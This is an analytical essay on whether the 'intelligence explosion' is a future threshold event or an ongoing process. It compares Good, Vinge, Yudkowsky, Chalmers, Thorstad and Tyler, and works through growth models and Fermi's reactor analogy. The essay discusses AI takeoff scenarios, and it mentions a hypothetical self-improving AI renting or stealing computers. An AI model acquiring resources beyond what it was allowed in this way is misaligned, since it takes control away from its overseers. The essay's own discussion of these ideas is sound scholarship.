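# Is the intelligence explosion a future event or an ongoing process? The dispute over the term

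## Where the phrase came from and the terms around it

The British statistician I. J. Good used the phrase "intelligence explosion" in print in 1965 to describe what would happen once machines could design better machines than people can. Some who use the phrase expect the explosion within years, while others think it has been going on for centuries or far longer, and both groups cite Good. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) quoted Good's paragraph in *The Coming Technological Singularity* to support his case for an event he expected between 2005 and 2030. Tyler quoted the same paragraph in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, but traced the explosion back to the first brains.

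### Good's paragraph, clause by clause

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to beat the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin, so one that outdid every living mathematician but could not plan a research project would not qualify.

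Good's next premise is that the design of machines is "one of these intellectual activities", which doesn't depend on a date. From the definition and this premise, he inferred that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". The missing step is that people will have built the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to build something better than itself, unless it is already at some upper limit. If the builders had powerful computers to help them, the machine has to out-design people with those computers, which is harder than out-designing people alone.

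I. J. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" and that human intelligence "would be left far behind". He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The definition makes the explosion a future event because it sets a threshold that no machine had crossed. The word "then" puts the explosion after that crossing, and the clause about leaving human intelligence behind also describes a future event. But the premise about design and the words "could design even better machines" describe a feedback loop in which a designer's output is a better designer, and such a loop can run at any level of ability.

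Readers also tend to read too much into "would then." Good's sentence is a conditional that makes an ultraintelligent machine sufficient for an explosion but doesn't make one necessary. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion of humans and their tools has been under way for centuries can accept the whole conditional, but has to reject the idea that Good's definition picks out the right starting point. Tyler does reject it, arguing that any intelligent system able to modify its own algorithm would suffice as a starting point.

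"Unquestionably" is the word in Good's paragraph that has held up worst. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the idea for decades at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), noted that many people have since questioned the claim. Good's paragraph gives no reason why one improvement should lead to another of the same size, and no figure for how long each should take.

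### What Good himself expected

The rest of the 1965 paper leaves little doubt that Good meant a future event. Good wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine exists, the best intellectual feats will perhaps come from people and machines in a very close relationship, which others called "symbiotic" and Good preferred to call "biomechanical". In Good's chess example, the machine brings speed and accuracy while the player brings imagination. Good hoped that by about 1980 such feats would encourage large grants for developing an ultraintelligent machine. Good therefore placed the human-machine partnership before the explosion.

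Good also thought the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would be short. The computer engineer B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there are easier ways to make human brains. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but thought it fairly probable that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one.

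Good had already described an explosion with a lower threshold in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a lecture for IBM. He imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he predicted, and machines will take over all the problems of science and technology. In 1965 he also required the machine to surpass everyone at everything, but his argument does not really use that requirement. In the 1959 lecture, Good also said that no mechanical brain below a "critical size" would be of much use. He therefore expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He welcomed work on ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

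In 1959 Good also guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain was 20 years away, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it would happen within a hundred years, which Good thought more likely than not. In the conclusions of the 1965 paper, Good called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) still pointed to an argument for such a machine within a few decades. The forecasts were poor, since the century ended without one, but they are good evidence that the phrase referred to a future event, because Good would not have forecast the start of something already under way.

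What Good meant does not bind later writers, of course. A phrase can outgrow its author, and this one had help from another word.

### How "singularity" got mixed in

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or a formula stops making sense. Vinge traced the word's application to human history to a 1950s conversation between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. Ulam recalled discussing how ever faster technological progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge observed that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. Vinge himself saw the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

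Vinge's essay nonetheless combines several ideas. It opens by describing the acceleration of technology as the central feature of the twentieth century. Vinge attributes the coming break to the creation of minds greater than human ones and lists four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, very intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expects such minds to create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, which is Good's loop, and credits Good with having "captured the essence of the runaway". He also calls the Singularity a point where existing models of the world must be discarded. An outline for a later talk by Vinge, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), lists Good's machine under only one of several possible paths, alongside an internet that comes to life.

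The 1993 essay places the Singularity in the future, but in one passage Vinge describes "intelligence amplification", the improvement of human thinking with computers and networks, as already under way, mostly unrecognised by the people doing it. Vinge guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Vinge treated this as a road to the Singularity, but a reader who cares more about the feedback loop than the threshold could as easily call it the Singularity's beginning.

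Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) shifted the word's meaning back towards trends. Kurzweil, an inventor, extrapolated exponential curves in computing and other technologies to predict human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated these ideas, now notes that "Singularity" has several meanings. In some of them it is only a time of very fast change, while in others it requires minds that surpass human ones.

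Philosophers and AI theorists did not agree on the word either. In his 2010 paper *The Singularity*, Chalmers reported that people by then often called the intelligence explosion the "singularity". Three years later Yudkowsky warned that the intelligence explosion is a different thesis from a general economic or technological speedup, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity'". Both were right about usage, so the word is ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described the transition as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His remark is quite ordinary if it describes a trend, but if it refers to Vinge's event, it would mean that superhuman minds have arrived.

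### Yudkowsky's three schools

Yudkowsky tried to separate the meanings of "Singularity" in a 2007 essay for MIRI, complaining that people mash them into "Singularity paste". He divided them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can date new inventions, including AI, with fair precision |
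| Event horizon | Vernor Vinge | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Minds smarter than the smartest humans would use their intelligence to make still smarter minds | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and the climb runs quickly to superintelligence |

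The core claims support each other, but the strong claims contradict each other. For example, extending today's trend in computer speeds to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, means predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. It also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds have taken over the research, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

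If the accelerating change school is right, the acceleration must already be happening, because the school's evidence is that change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and was faster then than 5,000 years ago. But an event horizon cannot arrive until a smarter-than-human mind exists.

The intelligence explosion is harder to classify. In Yudkowsky's wording of the core claim, the loop closes at a threshold, when technology creates minds "smarter than the smartest existing humans". But the reason given is that the smarter you get, the more intelligence you can apply to getting smarter, which involves no threshold. One of the essay's examples is people with brain-computer interfaces who design better brain-computer interfaces. If those interfaces count, it is fair to ask why a keyboard does not. The strong claim requires a rapid ascent to minds orders of magnitude more powerful than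 human ones, and nobody thinks that has already happened.

The MIRI essay gives the event horizon as the original meaning of "Singularity", but Vinge's essay, which made the word famous, already combined that idea with two others. It opens with accelerating change and quotes Good at length on the intelligence explosion.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. "Self" has a loose meaning here. Good described two versions, one in which a machine designs its successor and one in which a machine improves itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. He offered the second in response to a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears losing its job. Yudkowsky counted an AI as self-improving if it rewrites its own code,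 writes an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory, or earns money to rent more computers.

A stricter definition of self-improvement can make it provably slow. Under Matt Mahoney's definition, which Yudkowsky discussed, an isolated system improves itself only if its Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that would produce it) increases. One can then prove that self-improvement goes no faster than the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky accepted the proof but denied that it had any bearing on the world. He argued that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality" and that an AI does not need to be isolated, or to raise its Kolmogorov complexity, to invent powerful technology.

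Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a mechanism that may or may not produce an intelligence explosion, because each round of improvement could yield less than the one before.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it lasts, and sometimes on the shape of the curve. In a passage that Tyler quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that reaching human-level AI would be much harder than getting from there to superintelligence, and suggested that the second stage might take days rather than years. People call that a fast or "hard" takeoff, or "FOOM". Good's 1959 phrase "very short transition period" expresses a similar idea. A person can believe in recursive self-improvement (RSI) and expect a slow takeoff or no takeoff at all.

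### Three kinds of growth

How explosive the loop is depends on how its doublings are spaced. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil discussed this in 2001. A chart of Kurzweil's showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, later a thousand, and later a billion, all along the trend line of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the line past the point where minds a billion times as powerful as a human's would be doing the research. Kurzweil answered that those minds would be what kept the line going.

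Suppose human researchers, who think at a constant speed, double computer speeds every 18 months. If this continues forever, the growth is exponential, meaning that the doubling time is constant. After ten doublings, which take 15 years, computers are about a thousand times as fast. The curve keeps getting steeper but never reaches infinity.

Yudkowsky imagines researchers who run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling of computer speed takes them 18 months of thinking. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, but the researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes 9 months and the third takes 4.5. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … is 36, so the computers would reach infinite speed after 36 months.

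| Doublings completed | Months elapsed, human researchers | Months elapsed, researchers on the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 54 | 31.5 |
| 4 | 72 | 33.75 |
| 10 | 180 | 35.96 |

This is a finite-time singularity, meaning that the formula gives infinite speed at a definite date. The smooth version of the example shows why. Let y be the amount of thinking time the researchers have had. Speed grows exponentially with y, and y accumulates at the current speed, so in suitable units dy/dt = e^y. The solution is a speed of 1/(c − t), where c is the date of the singularity, so the speed doubles each time the remaining time halves. With these numbers, the smooth version reaches infinite speed after about 26 months, because the researchers benefit from each gain as it comes instead of waiting for a full doubling.

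Some growth falls between the two: it is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at any date. This happens if successive doublings take 18, 9, 6, 4.5, 3.6 months and so on, with the nth doubling taking 18/n months. Each doubling is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit. In this report, "accelerating growth" means any growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, whether or not it would reach infinity at some date. Confusingly, the accelerating change school mostly talks about plain exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant.

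Yudkowsky argued that faster researchers should beat the old trend by a good margin, but he did not regard the 36 months as a forecast, because real computers run into physical limits. In an impromptu reply in 2001, Kurzweil said the work might get harder at the same rate as the researchers got better. If every doubling needs twice as much thought as the one before, researchers who are twice as fast will still finish it in 18 months, and the feedback loop will continue indefinitely at the old exponential pace. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match exactly.

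The word "explosion" can refer to different growth curves. Tyler uses it to mean exponential growth from a chain reaction, as in a nuclear bomb, so by his definition a steady doubling every 18 months is already an explosion. Someone who expects the doubling time to shrink from 18 months to 9 and then 4.5 would see the same steady doubling as a sign that the explosion has not begun.

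## The view that it is a future event with a threshold

On the event view, an intelligence explosion begins when AI crosses some threshold that it has not yet reached. In a 2012 survey that Yudkowsky recommends as an overview, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon define the explosion as a chain of events that starts from human-level AI and leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than people. This definition excludes progress before human-level AI, however fast it is. Recent writers still use the phrase for something to come. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) discuss what may happen once AI systems can design and build more capable AI systems themselves. The title of Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also suggests that the explosion is still to come.

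A definition like this is useful only if something changes at the threshold. If AI research just gets slightly faster every year, any starting date is arbitrary, and the invention of the first computer would be as good a choice as any other. Chalmers and Yudkowsky both tried to say what changes.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses three labels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

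1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, so he was not relying on AI arriving soon.

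For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls extendible methods, which are methods that people can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but people cannot easily improve the process to produce more intelligent children. If people instead reach human level with a learning algorithm, they can probably improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

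The third premise introduces the explosion. It starts with an AI+ system, which is more intelligent than its human makers by some margin. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis": a system that is more intelligent by some proportion is also better, by the same proportion, at designing intelligent systems. The AI+ system can therefore design a successor that exceeds it by the same margin, the successor can do the same, and so on. If the margin is 10 per cent, the nth generation is 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as the human makers, and 49 generations give about a hundredfold increase.

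If the thesis fails, AI could go on improving AI forever with little overall effect. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and the infinite series compounds to a total gain of about 21 per cent.

In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers called proportionality "the key issue" and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, who defined a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't make Good's argument work. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach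 10 per cent better. The pupils' brains also limit how much they can improve, whereas an AI designer can at least change the AI's equivalent of a brain.

The economist Robin Hanson raised an objection that comes close to the process view. He argued that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and human culture keeps accumulating, so intelligence will eventually reach any level, with or without Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied that this leaves out the time limit. Three centuries of rising scores would add 90 points, which might bring people to AI+ but nowhere near AI++. Cultural growth is more powerful, but on Hanson's own account it took some 100,000 years to produce a gain of the size in question. Chalmers does not deny that intelligence was growing before AI, but he thinks it grew far too slowly to count as an intelligence explosion.

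### The Chicago reactor

Yudkowsky uses the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for what has to change, which is how much extra thinking ability a system gains when it uses its thinking ability to build bigger, faster or better-designed minds. He explains it with a number from reactor physics. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms, escape, or be absorbed by some other material. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. Each generation of neutrons is smaller than the last if k is below 1 and larger if k is above 1.

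In 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Each new layer raised k, because a neutron had more chances to hit uranium before it escaped. Fermi calculated that the pile would go critical, meaning that k would pass 1, between layers 56 and 57, so the team inserted rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, as they added the 57th layer. On 2 December they pulled a rod out six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. Yudkowsky reports that it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later. Those 14 doublings multiplied the count by about 16,000.

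The count levels off when k is below 1 because the average chain is finite. Stray neutrons are always starting new chains, and a chain that starts with one neutron contains on average 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, which is 10 if k is 0.9, 100 if k is 0.99 and 1,000 if k is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the sum grows without limit and the count no longer levels off.

Chain reactions were therefore running in the pile, and getting longer, well before it went critical. Someone who announced that morning that the chain reaction was already under way would have been right, but Fermi was looking for criticality. Similarly, AI can already be helping to build AI while the threshold is still ahead. This is the best answer that supporters of the event view have to people who point out that such help has begun.

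The reactor also had a second threshold, above which immediate, or "prompt", neutrons could sustain the reaction alone. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons were "delayed", because they came from the later breakdown of fission products. The final k was only 1.0006 with the delayed neutrons and 0.9946 without them, so the reactor was still below the second threshold. Because the reaction depended on delayed neutrons, the neutron count took two minutes to double. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A doubling takes about 1,155 generations at that k in either case, but the generation time, which is the time needed to go once round the loop, is much shorter with prompt neutrons alone. In a nuclear bomb k might be about 2.3, so the neutrons more than double in a single generation.

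Fermi's pile is a difficult case for Tyler's definition of an explosion as exponential growth from a chain reaction. Its chain reaction grew exponentially for 28 minutes, but it was not an explosion.

Yudkowsky adds in a footnote that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he is not arguing by analogy. He is right to be cautious, because the reactor shows only that a self-feeding process can have a sharp threshold. It does not show whether AI research has one, and nobody can calculate k for AI research as Fermi did for the pile. But someone who had watched only the neutron count that afternoon would have expected it to level off again, as it had every time before. If AI research does have such a threshold, nobody will be able to detect it from past trends, which is a good reason to keep a separate word for crossing it.

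### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky describes three cases for AI, according to the size of k.

| Case | k | Returns on reinvestment | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzle | Below 1 | Each further gain needs exponentially more computing | Human-level AI is possible but hardly worth its cost, and life goes on much as before |
| Combustion | Slightly above 1 | AI gets roughly the returns that human economies have always had | Economic growth speeds up gradually as AI takes over more of the work |
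| Explosion | Far above 1, with short waits | AI turns its gains into larger, faster and better-designed minds | The first system with sustained returns leaves people behind quickly |

In the fizzle, an amount of work w improves the AI by only log(w). If w is 1,000 units and the logarithm is natural, the first round yields 6.908. Reinvesting that along with the original 1,000 yields 6.915, and later rounds yield barely more. In Yudkowsky's version, people could build an artificial John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than the real one because the easy discoveries are gone, and a million copies would do only slightly better.

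In an intelligence explosion, the delay between improvements matters as much as k. A system that had to build a chip factory for every improvement would progress slowly, like a reaction that depends on delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky imagines one that avoids this wait by rewriting its own code, or by renting or stealing more computers. He compares an investment that returns a hundredfold in a year with one that returns 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the AI could repeat the second every hour, it would gain more than 6,000-fold in the year. That is a large assumption, and Yudkowsky himself expects changes to the code to reach a limit at some point.

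Yudkowsky attributes the combustion scenario to Hanson, who predicted that the world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, would come to double every month to every year. That would be stranger than anything in economic history, but Yudkowsky still does not count it as an intelligence explosion. In Hanson's model, businesses run software copies of human brains, so anyone with computers can have as many skilled workers as they like. The economy grows because there are more workers, and none of them is smarter than a person. The model does not cover whether a smarter mind could invent one smarter still, which was the whole point for Good. Yudkowsky thinks that making minds faster or larger adds more than increasing their number, and that designing them better adds more still, since no number of chimpanzees will do a human's intellectual work. He excludes a general speedup of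 the economy because it can happen without any mind getting better at making minds.

Hanson left the smarter minds out because he distrusts theories about things that nobody has observed. He prefers to extrapolate from past jumps in growth, of which he counts four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky replied with a point from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s, economists relied on a curve showing a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, but they had observed it while the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When the Fed stopped trying, people changed their expectations and the curve shifted. Growth rates that economists have measured in a world of human brains might also shift once the brains change. That is a decent reason to distrust Hanson's figures, but it doesn't provide better ones, and Yudkowsky admitted that his own model made only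 vague, qualitative predictions.

### Why farming, science and computers do not count

People have reinvested the gains from each great invention in making the next one, but Yudkowsky argues that they could never reinvest them in larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level algorithms for those neurons to run. All the technology in recorded history came from brains of essentially the same design, with a volume of about 1,250 cubic centimetres. Evolution did improve brains before that, but it never used the improved brains to make further improvements. After natural selection had produced *Homo erectus*, the next mutation was as random as the last. In neither history did a designer become better at designing through its own designs. Yudkowsky even says that if human brains stayed fixed and nothing else took over the thinking, the twenty-first century might plausibly produce roughly as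 much technological change as the twentieth.

Computers are the weak spot in this argument. In another footnote, Yudkowsky notes that the largest processors of the day had over two billion transistors and that engineers could no longer design them without computers. People and computers designed these chips together, and that partnership had been improving through its own products for decades. A defender of the event view can answer that the human half never got any faster, and that each round had to wait years for a new factory. That would make the partnership like a pile below criticality, or one that needed its delayed neutrons. The answer is fair, but accepting it means that the past differs from the explosion in k and generation time, not in kind. There can still be a threshold, since k also passed through 0.999 on its way to 1 in Chicago.

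People who hold the event view disagree about where the threshold lies. Yudkowsky calls Good's ultraintelligent machine sufficient "but far more than necessary". Natural selection cannot write a paper on computer science, yet it produced human intelligence after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. An AI smarter than evolution but less smart than a human programmer might do the same with a search of intermediate size, especially since it could use each improvement immediately. Chalmers also allows that the process could in principle start from a system well below human level, if that system could design something better than itself, though he considers people building AI+ the clearest case.

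Researchers keep trying new combinations of cleverness and brute search, and as of 2013 none had set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky therefore put the chance that the next such step would set one off at much less than 50 per cent, but he thought the chance that some step would in the coming decades was much higher. On this view, a threshold exists, but its location is unknown. A single machine doesn't have to cross it alone. Yudkowsky leaned towards one project pulling ahead of everyone else, but he also described a worldwide explosion in which many AIs trade improvements and none could take off alone. People would probably drop out of that trade, because nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain.

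### Thorstad's doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which he thinks its defenders have not supplied, though he does not call it physically impossible. If he is right, the event may never happen, but that does not support the idea that it is already happening, because a term can refer to a future event that never occurs.

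Some critics deny that intelligence is a single quantity. Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that it is, and raises the objection only once, against the claim that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who makes that claim has to say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent, and explain what that means.

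Chalmers had anticipated this kind of worry and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". Let G be any ability such that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. Programming might qualify. Let H be an ability that people care about, such as some kind of scientific reasoning, which rises whenever G rises far enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise with it. The argument then doesn't depend on a general scale of intelligence, but it does depend on H rising with G, and Chalmers admits that an explosion in programming might do little to improve the ability to make peace.

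Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law held only because companies kept adding people and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would also find good ideas increasingly hard to come by, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

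That seems right, but it matters how fast the difficulty rises. Chips doubled about 21 times over that period, or once every two years, so an eighteenfold fall in productivity means that each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the researchers run on the chips themselves. Each doubling then makes them twice as fast at a job that is 14 per cent harder, so the next one takes about 57 per cent as long. On these figures, diminishing returns slow the explosion but do not prevent it.

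The same arithmetic softens Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. In Bostrom's formula, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If effort rises in step with intelligence I and recalcitrance stays constant, then dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I² and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. Bostrom inferred falling recalcitrance from Moore's law, assuming that the effort behind it had been roughly constant. Thorstad is right that effort rose, but it rose only eighteenfold while the number of transistors rose by a factor of millions. Correcting for this changes I² only to about I¹·⁸, and intelligence still reaches infinity at a finite date.

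All of this assumes that twice the computing gives twice the research, and Thorstad's objection to that assumption is stronger. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Suppose that each doubling of the chips adds a fixed amount to the researchers' ability, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. Doublings at first get shorter, falling to about a third of their original length. From about the seventh, the 14 per cent outweighs the gain in ability, and they get longer again.

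Whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. In chess ratings, a fixed gap in points always means the same chance of winning, so a program that gains 100 points per doubling multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor each time. Chalmers anticipated this problem, noting that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Chess ratings can't show how much AI research a better system gets done, which is what matters here. Performance also depends on software as well as hardware. According to Yudkowsky, the chess computer Deep Blue was rated about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with a fifth of the computing power. A player with that advantage would win about 95 per cent of the points in a match.

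Chalmers's own evidence for the proportionality thesis is weak. He observes that the computing pioneer Alan Turing had only a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average human, yet it was enough for Turing to design a computer when an average human would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of the field, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, and that it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both objections succeed, so the example doesn't support the thesis, though the thesis might still hold.

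Bottlenecks are a harder objection for the event view. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast. Making the nine-tenths ten times faster makes the whole run 5.3 times as fast. A second tenfold improvement brings that to 9.2 and a third to 9.9, so the loop continues with smaller and smaller gains. Thorstad expects mining, factory construction and power generation to be such bottlenecks. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent system will look for a way around them, whereas the uranium bricks in a reactor never try to push the cadmium rod back out. This is a reason to expect the system to overcome some bottlenecks, but an explosion on the scale he describes requires it to overcome all the important ones. A tenfold speedup of research would still be a very large change.

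Nobody disputes that growth must stop somewhere. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in 2026. Thorstad uses this failed prediction to show that accelerating growth often slows down, and argues that an intelligence explosion has to last through several orders of magnitude. Physics seems to allow that. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and Yudkowsky estimates that thinking could run a million times faster without exotic hardware, so that a year's thought would take 31 seconds. Chalmers appeals to speed in case better designs run out early. He suggests that a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs.

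## The view that it is already under way

According to the process view, an intelligence explosion is already under way in people and machines together, and a machine that surpasses everyone would be a late stage of it. Tyler, a programmer who wrote essays and made videos about machine intelligence, defended this view in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*. The essay is undated, but it is from 2011 or earlier, because he cites it in *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, where he counts 15 years since Google began in 1996.

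### Tyler's argument

Tyler accepts that no intelligence explosion has happened yet by Good's definition, since no ultraintelligent machine was in sight when Tyler wrote. But he objects that the definition does not "carve nature at the joints", meaning it puts a boundary where the world has none. The feedback loop requires only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and he thinks people and their machines already form one, which he calls "the man-machine symbiosis". Engineers need computers to design a processor, as Yudkowsky also noted, and elaborate machinery to make it. Each new processor then goes into the machines that help produce the next.

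His best examples come from programming. When he started, he wrote everything in machine code, on computers with 32K of memory, most of which the screen display used, so he spent much of his time saving space. Later, compilers translated high-level languages into machine code, and other software managed memory. Refactoring tools rearranged code to make it easier to maintain without changing what it did, and other programs looked for errors and ran tests. He admitted that machines were not yet expert programmers, but he expected them to gradually take on more of the work, including changing their own source code.

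Tyler rejects the objection that the loop has not closed because humans design today's machines and individual humans are not getting smarter. He calls this a fallacy, because the designer is a network of people and machines, and both the machines and the network keep improving. He also counts keyboards, mice, eyes and hands as brain-computer interfaces of the kind Yudkowsky imagined, so people have had them for decades.

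On this account, companies are self-improving systems too, which makes a takeoff hard to time. Tyler asks whether, if Google built the first AI to take off, we should time the takeoff from 1996. That would mean counting 15 years of self-improvement with little sign of advanced AI. But a company of people and machines doesn't start to take off on a particular day, so any later start looks arbitrary as well. Choosing "when the singularity happens" as the end is no better, because it assumes that machines suddenly overtake people.

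He doubts that there will be one. In *Against The Singularity*, he argues that "human-level" intelligence is not a single level. Human ability runs from Einstein down to people who are barely conscious, and the range of ability that jobs require is wider still. Machines take over these jobs a few at a time, and had already replaced some bank tellers, checkout assistants and telephone operators. Any machine of roughly human level would probably be vastly better than people at some things and vastly worse at others.

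This is a good argument against a single date on which machines become as intelligent as people, but a much weaker one against Yudkowsky's threshold, which concerns the returns on reinvested thinking. Gradual change can still cross a threshold at a definite time, as it did in Fermi's pile, where k passed 1 on a particular afternoon even though each layer of bricks added only a little to it.

Tyler also thought that progress probably wouldn't jump once slow humans were no longer involved, because software would be writing most of the code by then and progress would already be fast. This reasoning is flawed because the remaining human work can still take up most of the time. Suppose a project takes people 100 hours, and machines then do 90 hours of that work a hundred times as fast. The project now takes 10.9 hours, and people account for 10 of them. If machines also do the rest at that speed,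 the project takes one hour, so replacing people in the last tenth of the work makes it almost eleven times as fast.

His second reason is stronger. People will want to review the code that machines write, but less often as they come to trust it. If the human work shrinks from ten hours to five and then to two, the speedup comes in steps, and nobody would call any one step the start of an explosion.

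Tyler expected a period of rapid progress but denied that it would begin suddenly. "We probably will see extremely rapid progress", he wrote, and he found this alarming because of what it could do to political and economic power. The writer J. Storrs Hall, who also doubted a sudden takeoff, had argued that an AI computer scientist would add only one more scientist to the field. Tyler replied that people could copy the AI.

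### Back to the first brains

Tyler defines intelligence as skill at turning sensory input into action to reach goals with limited resources. He thinks it has been exploding "for millions of years". He dates the start to the evolution of brains, which let animals try out an action in simulation before risking it. The process sped up when animals began to use their intelligence to choose mates, and again with non-genetic inheritance, tools, networks and the internet. He held much the same view by August 2009, when *Ultimate Encephalization Quotient* described brains as proliferating on an exponential curve.

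The step about mate choice partly answers Yudkowsky, who said that the brains evolution improved played no part in making further improvements. If animals choose clever partners, their brains influence the next generation's brains, though without designing them.

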